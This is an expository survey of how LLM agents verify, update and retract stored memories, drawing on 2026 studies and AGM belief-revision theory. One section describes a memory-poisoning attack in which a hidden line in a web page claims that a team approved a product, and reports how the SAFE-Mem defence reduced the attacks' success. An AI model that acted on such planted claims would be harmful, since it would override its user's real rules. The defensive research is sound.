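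An agent may have time to check only a few of the claims worth checking. Nakayashiki gave agents six one-line memories, each linked to an archived source, and let them inspect two sources before making a business decision. One memory was a warning not to repeat a discount because it had hurt renewals, but a later analysis in the archive withdrew that concern and approved discounts. An agent that requested this memory's source received both the original record and the correction. A competitor then cut its prices again, which made a discount tempting.

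Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI inspected the source of a settled-sounding warning in 20% of episodes in the main run and 23% in a repeat with new wording, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. When Nakayashiki replaced the warning with neutral text, the models inspected the same source in 67% and 73% of episodes. It is unclear from the experiments why the models checked the warning less often, though Nakayashiki's earlier work found that agents mostly check memories that support the plan they already have.

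About three in four decisions still followed the warning when it was out of date (77% in the main run, 75% in the repeat and 75% in a second scenario about an unreliable vendor). In the two discount runs, all 69 agents that saw the correction acted in line with it, compared with 3 of the 231 that did not see it.

Nakayashiki then replaced one of each agent's two choices with the source of the warning. In six runs covering sixteen models in all, this raised the share of decisions that agreed with the current record by 61 to 81 percentage points. Individual models gained from zero points, when they had already inspected the source every time, to 100. The change made little difference when the archive supported the warning.

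The models also reached the source more often when they were allowed more checks: in 5% of episodes with one check, 17% with two, 42% with three and 89% with four. Random choice would have reached it in 17%, 33%, 50% and 67% of episodes, so the models neglected the warning only when they had three or fewer checks.

Replacing an agent's choice of what to check requires knowing which memory is stale, and a real system would not have that information. Nakayashiki therefore tried a one-sentence rule that told agents to prefer checking memories that set a limit on one of their options. The store for this test contained three such memories, only one of them stale. When agents had two checks, the rule raised the share that inspected the stale memory's source from 10% to 99.7%. Decisions that agreed with the correction rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. A similar rule that favoured the oldest memories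 had no effect.

Showing agents the date of each memory's latest source record had no clear effect on whether they checked the stale warning's source. Three of the six memories had newer records, and the share of agents that inspected the warning's source changed by −4.0 points (95% interval −11.3 to +3.3). The dates seem to have shifted checks towards another memory with a newer source. A new date is a reason to think a memory may be wrong, but it doesn't show whether a correction would change the decision. A prohibition on a tempting option is more likely to matter, because the agent might choose that option if the prohibition no longer held.

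The scenario favoured the one-sentence rule because the stale memory happened to restrict the tempting option. If the stale record is an ordinary supporting fact, the same rule could use both checks on warnings that are still correct. Nakayashiki wrote the memories and the corrections, and the experiments do not show how often real warnings go stale. In the version where the warning still held, agents that did not check it usually made the right decision.

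The wording of such a rule also matters, and its effect varies between models. A follow-up paper, *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (Nakayashiki, 2026), tested instructions that described which memory to check, such as a memory that could count against an option the agent was not planning to take. Across 72 generated scenarios, Claude Opus 5 chose the intended memory in 286 of 288 episodes, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 285. Those counts fell to 167 and 48 when the memory's identifier was added to the description, although this should have made the instruction clearer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same addition raised the rate by 75 percentage points. A developer would need to test a rule like this on the model that will use it.

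### Good enough as a description, but not as a rule or a permission

Some claims need no check for one use, while no check of their accuracy could make them suitable for another. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Mem*, put the uses of a claim in order, according to how much they bind the agent:

description < attribute < preference < rule < permission

A description reports what a source said. An attribute is a fact about a person or thing, and a preference guides choices made for someone. A rule applies whenever its condition holds, and a permission changes what the agent may do or whom it may trust. SAFE-Mem labels each claim with its kind and with the highest level its source can establish. The agent may use the claim only up to the lower of the two.

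In the paper's example, Alice tells her assistant to remember that her team buys only services hosted in the EU, and asks it to summarize a review of password managers. According to a hidden line in the review, her team has approved a product called LockNest. This claim is a permission, but a web page can establish only a description, so SAFE-Mem treats the claim as a description. Alice's own statement is a rule, which she has the authority to make.

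Three weeks later, if Alice asks what the review said, the assistant can mention the supposed approval. But if she asks which password manager her team should adopt, SAFE-Mem leaves the approval out and the assistant applies the EU rule. Checking the page again would confirm that it contains the line about LockNest, but the assistant would have to ask Alice whether her team approved anything.

Li and colleagues tested the SAFE-Mem defence against attacks that plant false preferences, policies and permissions in an assistant's memory. With the model GPT-5.6-terra, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 26.7% to 2.6%. The assistant also recalled more of what users had asked it to remember, with the share rising from 75.9% to 86.3%. A defence that withheld everything derived from outside sources stopped about as many attacks, but the assistant then recalled only 9.6% of what users had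 asked it to remember.

SAFE-Mem was less effective when a document merely suggested something about the user. The assistant avoided stating the suggestion as fact in only 48% of these cases, up from 35% without the defence. The system also depends on a language model to decide which kind of claim a question needs. GPT-5.6-terra agreed with human labels on 85% of questions, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini on 69%.

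The labels control what a source may establish, but they don't show whether the source is right. If Alice gives her assistant a wrong address, the claim has enough authority for the assistant to send a parcel there. Only checking the address itself could reveal the mistake.

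## Marking a claim as replaced, withdrawn or disputed

When new information contradicts a stored claim, the agent has to decide what to do with the old record. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) compares three designs using the example of a client with a $30,000 budget. The agent receives a message that the client has raised the budget to $50,000, and a week later the client explains that the increase was a mistake. An archive keeps every message, and the agent works out the current budget each time it needs the figure. An overwriting store replaces the old figure as soon as a new one arrives. A commit-and-retain store also updates the current figure at once, but it keeps the old figure and records what replaced it.

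| Message | Archive | Overwriting store | Commit-and-retain store |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The budget is $30,000." | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 (current) |
| "The client has raised it to $50,000." | $30,000 and $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 (current), $30,000 (superseded) |
| "The rise was a mistake." | Both figures and the correction | Nothing, or still $50,000 | $30,000 (current), $50,000 (revoked) |

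The last message does not repeat the old figure, so the overwriting store has lost it. The archive still contains the answer, but the agent has to piece it together from three messages.

### Keeping every version

An archive usually finds records by their similarity to the question, and old and new versions of a fact are about equally similar to it. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rode for. The search put an outdated version first for 53% of 468 questions. Sorting the two best matches by date raised the share with the current version first from 46% to 92.5%.

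Returning the current record first was not enough, because a model also reads the results below it. Murshed compared two stores whose searches returned the same first record for every question, nearly always the current one. The stores differed only in whether older versions could appear below it. Without dates, Qwen2.5-14B answered 33% of questions correctly when older versions were present and 98% when they were not. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 68% and 98%. Adding the year to each record removed the gap for Qwen and cut it to 1.5 points for GLM. An archive with reliable dates can therefore work well, at least for facts like these, most of which had changed only once.

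Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, found a similar effect with only four statements in the prompt. They numbered the statements and told the models that higher numbers replace lower ones. Swapping one unrelated statement for an outdated answer cut accuracy from 100% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B, and to 88% for the larger Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the outdated answer. Many of those answers were true in the real world, while the "updates" were invented, such as one that replaced Beaumarchais with Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. The models' training may therefore explain part of the effect.

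### Overwriting the old value

A store that overwrites old records avoids this contradiction, but only if it can match two statements about the same fact. When every record in Murshed's test gave the subject's full name, a store that matched names exactly returned the current version first 97% of the time. When later records used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the rate fell to 17% because the store filed most updates as new facts. Approximate matching of names in both the records and the questions raised the rate to 83%, and a list of known short forms raised it to 91%.

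Overwriting also relies on reports arriving in order. Murshed made an old report arrive after the newer one for half of the facts, and the rate with full names fell from 97% to 49%. A store that overwrote only when the incoming record had a later date avoided this problem, but it did just as badly when the dates were scrambled. After a wrong overwrite, the agent sees a single unqualified record and no sign that anything is missing.

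A model that decides what to delete can also remove the wrong facts. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a model keeps, rewrites or deletes related records whenever a new statement arrives. When GLM-4.6 made these decisions, the current version of a fact came first in the search results 95% of the time. Qwen2.5-14B deleted facts about people and organizations that the new statement did not mention, and for 13% of facts the search results contained no version.

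### P-Mem's operations and the budget rollback

P-Mem is Qin and Lu's commit-and-retain system. A language model turns each message into facts, each with a key, such as "client budget", and a value. For each fact, the model then chooses an operation:

| Operation | Current value afterwards | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The new value | The old value becomes superseded |
| Reject | The new value | The old value becomes contradicted, meaning wrong and not just outdated |
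| Contest | The old value, flagged as disputed | The new value stays as an alternative |
| Resolve | The alternative that wins | The others become contradicted |
| Revoke | The value before the withdrawn one, if any | The withdrawn value becomes revoked |

If a message merely confirms the current value, P-Mem adds it as further support.

In the budget example, the message about the rise leads to an *accept*. P-Mem makes $50,000 current and links it to the $30,000 it superseded. The client's correction leads to a *revoke*. The software marks $50,000 as revoked, follows the link and makes $30,000 current again, so no model has to reconstruct the earlier figure. Two retractions in a row go back two versions. If the client had instead written "the real figure is $40,000", a *reject* would have made $40,000 current and marked $50,000 as contradicted.

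In Pollock's terms, the message about the rise was a defeater for the $30,000 claim, and the correction defeats that defeater. The agent can therefore believe the old figure again if nothing else has undermined it since. Any expiry date should still run from the original message. If the agent has written a proposal based on $50,000, restoring the budget record does not correct the proposal.

*Contest* suits two reports that disagree when nothing shows which is right. P-Mem keeps using the earlier report until someone settles the question. If supplier S disputes R4, the note about its missed deliveries, the note would stay in use but be flagged as disputed. This favours the earlier report, which is a poor rule when that report is an accusation. The agent could instead give no answer until someone has checked. In a simulated agent task, *StateFuse* (2026) found it safer to keep a conflict visible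 and let the agent abstain than to choose one answer before verification. The benefit came mainly from showing the conflict and allowing abstention, and simpler stores that kept both claims showed conflicts just as well.

### P-Mem's gains and remaining errors

Qin and Lu tested retraction with 140 cases about the location of household objects. One message wrongly reported that an object had moved, and a later message withdrew the report without repeating the original location. P-Mem restored the original location every time, but never did so when it was run without its retained versions. An agent that searched an archive recovered 98% of locations when the retraction came immediately and 92% when 32 unrelated events came in between. For a single retraction, keeping the old value mattered much more than a special operation to restore it.

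The operations helped more when a fact changed repeatedly. After eight moves, P-Mem still gave the right location every time, while the archive agent's accuracy fell to 25%. The archive search found the relevant messages but returned them in order of similarity. Accuracy rose to 64% when each message carried a number showing when it arrived, and to 94% when the agent received the object's messages in order of arrival. When two reports conflicted and a later check settled which was right, P-Mem answered correctly 98% of the time, compared with 57% for the archive agent.

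These tests used short messages with obvious keys, and ordinary conversation was harder. On questions about updated facts in LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories, P-Mem's committed values gave 53% correct answers, compared with 69% for a plain search of the messages. They also gave more outdated answers (33% against 24%). This was mainly because Qwen3-4B, the small model writing the records, missed facts that users mentioned in passing. In one case, a figure rose from $350,000 to $400,000 in an aside about looking forward to owning a home, and the model recorded neither number. A larger model recorded both and raised overall accuracy to 62%, but it still filed versions of the same fact under different keys, so many old values stayed marked as current.

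Qin and Lu had more success when they searched the original messages and dropped those that a later message seemed to supersede. This cut outdated answers from 24% to 11%, but accuracy fell from 69% to 65% because the pruning also removed some evidence the agent needed. Across all 500 questions in the benchmark, the same pruning lowered accuracy from 53% to 46%. A question such as "how many films have I watched?" needs every entry, but the software wrongly treated separate films as successive versions of one fact.

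On MemoryAgentBench, which contains long lists of invented facts, an archive with order numbers did about as well as P-Mem on questions about a single fact (94% and 95% with the shortest list). P-Mem did better on questions that combine several facts (41% against 14%), because each fact it looked up had only one current value. With the longest list, the scores were 11% and 8%, too close to show which was better.

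Some of the low scores reflect faults in the benchmark. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, wrote a program that applies the benchmark's rule that the newest statement overrides earlier ones. It answered only 80% of the questions. For 67 questions, the official answer followed from overwritten statements but not from current ones. For example, a later statement replaces New Delhi with Grosseto as India's capital, but the answer key still says New Delhi.

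### When a fact held and when the agent believed it

A list of superseded and revoked values still leaves some questions about the past unanswered. Suppose the agent learns on March 10 that the client's budget rose on March 1, and sends a $45,000 proposal on March 12. On March 17 the client says the budget is $30,000. The client may mean that the rise never happened, or that it happened but has been reversed.

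| Question about March 12 | The rise never happened | The rise was real until March 17 |
|---|---|---|
| What was the budget? | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| What did the agent believe it was? | $50,000 | $50,000 |

A store needs two time axes to answer both questions. *Valid time* is when a fact held in the world, and *transaction time* is when the store treated it as true. A store with both is *bitemporal*. Someone reviewing the proposal can then see that the agent acted on the information it had and, separately, whether that information was right. The two axes also distinguish a stale claim from one that was never true, because both have a transaction time but only the stale claim has a valid time.

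Two time axes also help with reports that arrive late. If a February email giving a budget of $25,000 arrives on March 20, a store that records only the order of arrival will treat $25,000 as the latest figure. A bitemporal store can record that the figure dates from February.

Zep, a memory system for agents, and its graph engine Graphiti store facts as links between things, each with the interval in which it was valid. When a newer fact contradicts an old one, they close the old fact's interval but keep the link. In Murshed's test, Graphiti correctly marked the old fact as invalid in 157 of 179 cases, but its default search ignored the marks and returned the current fact first only 35% of the time. When Murshed ranked valid facts first, the rate rose to 83%.

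Graphiti also failed Qin and Lu's retraction test. It still had every original location stored, but it restored none of them. It recorded each retraction as another fact and had no operation for reopening an interval it had closed. Dates preserve the history, but the agent also needs a search that takes them into account and a way to undo a mistaken update.

### Withdrawing a claim before finding a replacement

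An agent may find out that an old claim no longer holds before it knows what should replace it. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang et al., 2026) tested this with an agent that chose a tool for each task and remembered which tools had worked. Partway through, the correct tool changed without notice. The table gives the share of tasks that succeeded during this reversal, first in a simulation and then in a version that ran real tools on real files.

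| Memory | Simulation | Real files |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 29.8% |
| Append-only (keep everything active) | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| Last write wins | 21.0% | 20.3% |
| Clear memory after failures | 79.6% | 77.1% |
| TEPA | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Append-only memory did worse than no memory because it kept recommending the old tool, whereas an agent without memory sometimes picked the right one. Last-write-wins failed because in this experiment it saved only successes, so the old record stayed until the agent succeeded with another tool, and the old record made that less likely. On MemoryAgentBench, where updates were stated directly, last-write-wins and TEPA both scored 89%.

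TEPA withdraws a record on the evidence of failures alone. It estimates the chance that a record is still valid as

q = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2)

where s counts observations that support the record and f counts those that conflict with it. TEPA revokes the record if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This test alone would be slow, because a record with 20 successes would need 49 failures. TEPA therefore also revokes a record if its recent success rate falls below 34%, once there are at least three outcomes to judge from. If "recent" means the last three, two failures are enough. The revoked record stays in an archive, and the agent can use the tool again if new evidence supports it.

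The size of TEPA's advantage depends on the set-up, in which simple programs rather than language models chose the tools, and the software always knew which earlier record a new outcome concerned. In a separate test of changing user preferences, the version of TEPA that tries out new records before using them scored 91% overall, no better than an agent with no memory. Append-only memory still did much worse than no memory in that test, with 14% success during the reversal compared with 84%.

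### Changes that nobody states

People often reveal a change without saying that an earlier statement no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 such scenarios, each hidden in a long chat history. Half contain a direct conflict, in which both statements concern the same thing. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. The other half contain a propagated conflict, in which a change in one thing undermines a belief about another. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg, and the agent should stop assuming that the user can cycle.

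Each scenario has three questions. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes the old fact is true, for example by asking for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third asks for help that depends on the new situation, such as a commuting plan for the week, without mentioning either fact.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% overall, the best result among the models tested for the May 2026 paper. The table compares it with a much weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, with and without CUPMem, a memory system that Chao and colleagues designed for the problem.

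| Conflict and question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, asked outright | 92% | 30% | 91% |
| Direct, old fact presupposed | 30% | 0% | 78% |
| Direct, request for help | 71% | 11% | 32% |
| Propagated, asked outright | 69% | 9.5% | 89% |
| Propagated, old fact presupposed | 14% | 0% | 75% |
| Propagated, request for help | 55% | 1.5% | 43% |
| Overall | 55.2% | 8.7% | 68.0% |

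Gemini usually identified a direct change when asked about it, but in most cases accepted the old fact when the question presupposed it. Better retrieval alone would not have fixed this. When the question presupposed the old fact, LightMem, the best existing memory system that Chao and colleagues tested, found the new evidence in 77.5% of cases but still answered incorrectly in 99% of those. One reason is that the old records still counted as current. LightMem often recalled them when new evidence came in, but classified only 3.3% of those it recalled as needing an update.

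CUPMem makes that judgement before anyone asks a question. It extracts possible changes from each new conversation and looks for older records they might affect, including records on related subjects. If the user moves to another city, for instance, it checks records about their commute. A language model then decides whether to keep each old record, mark it stale, replace it or mark the current value as unknown. When the agent answers a question, it may treat only active records as current, and CUPMem blocks any premise in the question that relies on a stale record.

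CUPMem still scored only 32% and 43% on requests for help, below Gemini without any memory system. Sun and He (2026) offer a partial explanation in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*. A list of weekend ideas can depend on the user living in Seattle without naming Seattle, so checking the statements in the draft will not expose the outdated assumption. Their system, StateAuditor, starts from the stored changes and checks whether the draft fits each new value. In August 2026, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing drafts and GPT-5.5 repairing them, it scored 73.6% on all 400 scenarios, compared with 39.5% for retrieval alone. It scored 80.5% and 75.5% on requests for help.

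This version also altered 80% of answers in conversations where nothing had changed, mostly by adding an unnecessary question for the user. A version that only repaired errors altered 3% of those answers and scored 72.3%.

Scores on the propagated conflicts have risen too. *TRACE* recast them as cases where an agent returns to a team after an absence, so its scores are not directly comparable with the originals. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70% with ordinary storage and 89% with TRACE's checks on which memories were still usable. In a smaller comparison using a Qwen model, CUPMem scored 81% and TRACE 59%, but CUPMem used four times as many tokens. The original 55.2% therefore no longer reflects what agents can do, and none of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026.

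### When to delete a record instead of demoting it

For most claims, marking a record as superseded or revoked is safer than deleting it, because the agent can then undo a mistaken update and explain its past decisions. Murshed warns against overwriting when the history is itself the record, as in an audit or a disputed claim about a person. Keeping the record can also stop the agent from repeating an old error. If the agent deletes R1, the purity claim based on a forged certificate, it may save the same claim again the next time it opens the certificate. Keeping R1 marked as retracted, with a note about the forgery, would give the agent a reason not to save the claim again.

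If someone pastes a password into a conversation by mistake, the agent should delete it and its owner should change it, because someone could read the password whatever status the record has. Graphiti's search results show how easily a demoted record can resurface in ordinary use, and an attacker who copied the store would get the history as well. Personal information may also need to be deleted. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. Sun and He point out that logs of changed beliefs help developers more than users, who still need controls to delete and correct what an agent stores about them.

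Deletion works only if it reaches every copy. P-Mem keeps both the original message and the value it extracted, and summaries, search indexes and backups may hold further copies. Deletion can also prevent a rollback. If the agent has erased the $30,000 figure, it can't restore it when the $50,000 figure is revoked.

The store can limit this damage by erasing the value but leaving an empty marker with the deletion date. A rollback that reaches the marker should then return "unknown" instead of skipping to an older value. The marker's label also needs care, because an empty record called "date of cancer diagnosis" still reveals the diagnosis.

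## Belief-revision theory: choosing what to give up

Each message about the client's budget concerned a single record, so the agent knew which one to change. But a new fact may conflict with several records taken together. Suppose the purchasing agent's store holds R1 (supplier S's solvent is pure enough) and R2 (protocol P can use any solvent that is pure enough), and the laboratory has not yet run the test behind R5. A technician then reports that protocol P cannot use S's solvent. R1 and R2 together imply that it can. If the technician is right, at least one of the two records is false, but the agent cannot work out which by logic alone.

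Belief-revision theory is about choosing which beliefs to give up. Its standard version, the AGM model, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson came to the subject by studying changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors by studying "if" sentences.

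### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a *belief set*, K, which contains every sentence that logically follows from it. If Cn(K) is the set of those sentences, then K = Cn(K). An agent whose belief set contains R1 and R2 therefore also believes R3 (protocol P can use S's solvent) and "S's solvent is pure enough or Charles Dickens wrote *Hamlet*". No real reasoner has all these beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi read the belief set as what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they have worked it out.

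| Operation | Symbol | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | K + p | Adds p and removes nothing |
| Contraction | K ÷ p | Removes p, and enough else that the rest no longer implies p |
| Revision | K ∗ p | Adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent |

Expansion has only one possible result, Cn(K ∪ {p}). If p contradicts K, that result is useless, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence. Revision therefore makes room for p first. The *Levi identity* defines it as

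K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

where ¬p means "not p". To accept the technician's report, the agent first withdraws R3, which the report denies, and then adds the report. Deleting R3 by itself would achieve nothing, because R3 would follow again from R1 and R2. The contraction has to break that argument, and this is where the agent must choose.

Contraction is also useful on its own. If S's certificate proves to be a forgery, the agent should contract by R1 rather than revise by "not R1", because the forgery undercuts R1 without rebutting it.

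### The postulates

Instead of prescribing one procedure, AGM lists conditions, called postulates, that a rational operation should satisfy. These are the six basic postulates for revision:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The new belief set contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The agent accepts the new information. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds only p and what follows from p and its old beliefs. |
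| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If p conflicts with nothing, the agent gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | The agent ends up with a contradiction only if p is one. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the information makes no difference. |

Two supplementary postulates deal with information that has several parts. Together they require that

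K ∗ (p ∧ q) = (K ∗ p) + q, if ¬q ∉ K ∗ p

If q is compatible with what the agent believes after learning p, then learning "p and q" at once has the same result as learning p and then adding q.

The postulates aim at *minimal change*, but they do not guarantee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent satisfies the postulates for revision even if it discards all its old beliefs whenever new information contradicts any of them. Such an agent would forget the laboratory's address on hearing that protocol P cannot use S's solvent. Some theorists have added postulates to protect beliefs unrelated to the new information.

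### How entrenchment chooses between R1 and R2

To withdraw R3, an AGM agent considers the largest parts of its belief set that do not imply R3. One such part keeps R1 without R2, and another keeps R2 without R1. The agent selects the best of these parts and keeps only the beliefs that all the selected parts share. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that a contraction satisfies their six basic postulates if and only if it works this way.

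Gärdenfors proposed to base the selection on *epistemic entrenchment*, an ordering of beliefs by their value for inquiry and deliberation. The least entrenched beliefs go first. The ordering has to respect logic: if p implies q, then q must be at least as entrenched as p, because the agent cannot give up q and keep p. When the agent contracts by p, and p is not a logical truth, it keeps another belief q exactly when

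p < (p ∨ q)

which means that "p or q" is more entrenched than p.

Adam Grove showed in 1988 that a ranking of possible situations gives the same results, and a ranking is easier to follow. For simplicity, read R2 as a claim about S alone: if S's solvent is pure enough, protocol P can use it. Suppose the agent considers a bad certificate more plausible than a mistake in the protocol, and ranks the four possibilities like this, with 0 as the most plausible:

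| Is the solvent pure enough? | Can P use it? | Rank | Which record is false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0 | None |
| No | No | 1 | R1 |
| No | Yes | 2 | R1 |
| Yes | No | 3 | R2 |

The technician's report rules out both situations in which P can use the solvent. The more plausible of the remaining two has rank 1, so the agent keeps R2, gives up R1 and concludes that the solvent is impure. That conclusion follows from the report and R2, so the report supports it, unlike the forged certificate. If the agent swapped ranks 1 and 3, it would keep R1 and give up R2. If it ranked the two remaining situations equally, it would accept the report and leave open which record was wrong.

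A belief's entrenchment is the rank of the most plausible situation in which it is false, which is 1 for R1, 3 for R2 and 1 for R3. Gärdenfors's rule then gives the same answer. R2 stays because "R3 or R2" is equivalent to R2, whose entrenchment of 3 is higher than R3's 1. R1 goes because "R3 or R1" is false only in the situation with rank 1, so it is no more entrenched than R3.

### Recovery and Cleopatra's children

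Contraction has postulates much like those for revision, and one more that theorists have disputed for decades. *Recovery* requires that

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p

Under the recovery postulate, an agent that gives up p and then accepts it again should have all its original beliefs back. The postulate is meant to stop the agent from giving up too much, and it often gives a reasonable result. For example, someone who stops believing there is a dollar in their pocket, and then believes it again, seems to end up with the same beliefs as before.

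In the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's counterexample to Recovery, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend then reveals that the book is a historical novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. Later, a reliable source reports that she did have a child. The reader should accept this without concluding that she had both a son and a daughter, but Recovery restores both beliefs.

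This happens because belief sets contain so many consequences. While the reader trusted the book, their belief set contained the sentence "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter". That sentence doesn't imply that she had a child, so Recovery requires the reader to keep it when they give up the belief in a child. When the reliable source confirms a child, the leftover sentence restores the rest of the novel's story. The reader believed the sentence only because of the novel, but a belief set doesn't record that.

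Dropping Recovery while keeping belief sets has proved hard. Under one alternative, severe withdrawal, any two beliefs (other than logical truths) include at least one that cannot be given up without losing the other. A scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but severe withdrawal prevents this for at least one of them.

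### Belief bases

A *belief base* is a finite list of explicit beliefs, without all their consequences. If the reader's base contains only "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter", the reader must remove both to stop believing that she had a child. No conditional is left in the base, so the later report that she had a child restores only that belief.

Two agents can draw the same conclusions from different bases and react differently to the same news. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and, separately, that Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Both expect Smith to vote for the subsidy. When they learn that the party will oppose it, Abe still expects her to vote for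 it, but Bob now expects her not to.

An agent's store resembles a belief base, except that it usually contains conclusions as well as basic beliefs. In a base that lists only R1 and R2, R3 disappears automatically if the agent withdraws R1. If the agent has also saved R3 as a note, R3 counts as a basic belief under the theory and stays. The agent can avoid this by recording that R3 came from R1 and R2, as truth-maintenance systems do.

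One way to withdraw a claim from a base is *kernel contraction*, in which the agent finds every minimal set of records that implies the claim and removes at least one record from each. Suppose the store has all five records, and the successful test in R5 implies that protocol P can use S's solvent. The minimal sets that imply R3 are then {R3}, {R5} and {R1, R2}. To accept the technician's report, the agent would have to give up R3, R5 and at least one of R1 and R2.

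Bases are also better for handling contradictions. There is only one inconsistent belief set, the one that contains every sentence, so an agent that reaches it can't tell what it used to believe. A base that contains both R5 and the technician's report is also inconsistent, but it keeps them as separate records, so the agent can save the conflicting report first and resolve the conflict later by removing one of them.

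### Revision and update

New information can correct an old belief, or it can mean that the world has changed. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued that these call for different operations, which they called *revision* and *update*. In the standard example, an agent knows that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. If someone tells it that the item is a book, it should conclude that there is no magazine. But if someone tells it that a book has just been put on the table, it should not draw that conclusion, because the magazine may have been there already.

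Revision eliminates possibilities. The agent started with two, "only a book" and "only a magazine", and the first message rules out the second. Update changes each possibility separately. After someone puts a book down, there is still no magazine if there was only a book before, but there are now both if there was only a magazine.

The same mistake could do damage in a laboratory. Suppose the agent knows that exactly one of two drums of solvent is contaminated. If an analysis finds contamination in drum 1, the agent can conclude that drum 2 is uncontaminated. If the agent is instead told that someone has just spilled acid into drum 1, it learns nothing about drum 2, but it would declare drum 2 safe if it treated the message as a revision.

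Update suits a claim that has gone stale, while revision suits one that was never true. Katsuno and Mendelzon suggested attaching a time to each sentence, so that the agent stores "exactly one drum was contaminated at 9:00" and "drum 1 was contaminated at 11:00". The second sentence does not imply that drum 1 was contaminated at 9:00, so the agent can't wrongly conclude that drum 2 is clean. These times correspond to valid time in a bitemporal store.

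### Revising more than once

AGM describes a single change. The agent uses its ranking to choose a new belief set, but the postulates do not determine the new ranking, which it will need for the next change. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates in 1997:

| Postulate | Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | q implies p | (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q |
| DP2 | q implies ¬p | (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q |
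| DP3 | K ∗ q implies p | (K ∗ p) ∗ q implies p |
| DP4 | K ∗ q does not imply ¬p | (K ∗ p) ∗ q does not imply ¬p |

The idea is that learning p should preserve the order among the situations where p is true and the order among those where p is false. Only the position of the two groups relative to each other may change.

DP2 gives the right answer in the budget example. Let K contain the belief that the budget is $30,000, and let p be the claim that it is $50,000. If the agent accepts p and then learns that it is false, DP2 requires (K ∗ p) ∗ ¬p = K ∗ ¬p. Since K already implied ¬p, the result is K, and the agent again believes the budget is $30,000. The ranking may still differ from the original one, so the agent may respond differently to later information.

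The postulates allow many ways of revising beliefs. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) describes three rules for reordering situations by plausibility after learning p. A *conservative* rule moves only the most plausible situations where p is true to the top. A *moderate* rule puts all situations where p is true ahead of all those where it is false. A *radical* rule permanently excludes the situations where p is false. Suppose the agent starts with the ranking given earlier and accepts the technician's report, and a new analysis then shows that S's solvent is pure enough after all.

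| Rule | Order after the technician's report | Belief after the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Impure and unusable; pure and usable; impure and usable; pure and unusable | P can use the solvent |
| Moderate | Impure and unusable; pure and unusable; pure and usable; impure and usable | P cannot use it, so R2 is wrong |
| Radical | Impure and unusable; pure and unusable | P cannot use it, so R2 is wrong |

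The conservative agent abandons the technician's report, although the analysis measured only purity. The moderate agent keeps the report and gives up the protocol's rule. Both methods of revision satisfy Darwiche and Pearl's postulates. The radical agent agrees with the moderate one for now, but if the technician later admits to a mistake, it will already have ruled out every situation in which P can use the solvent.

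There is some reason to prefer the moderate rule. In *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, Aravanis (2025) reports that Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets studied such rules as learning methods. Under suitable assumptions, an agent using the moderate rule can find the truth wherever any method could, whereas the conservative rule, which makes the smallest change at each step, sometimes fails.

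### Rejecting new information

The Success postulate requires an agent to believe whatever it is told. This would be dangerous for an assistant that reads web pages, since a page with the hidden line "the team has approved LockNest" would make it believe that. Almeida and Casals also point out that, oddly, new information overrides even the most entrenched beliefs when it arrives but has no special protection afterwards, so the next message can override it just as easily.

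*Non-prioritized* revision drops Success, and there are several versions:

- In *semi-revision*, the agent accepts a conflicting claim only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts.
- In *screened revision*, which Makinson proposed in 1997, the agent protects a core of beliefs and rejects anything inconsistent with them.
- In *credibility-limited revision*, the agent accepts only claims from a set it has classed as credible.
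- In *selective revision*, the agent may accept part of a claim.

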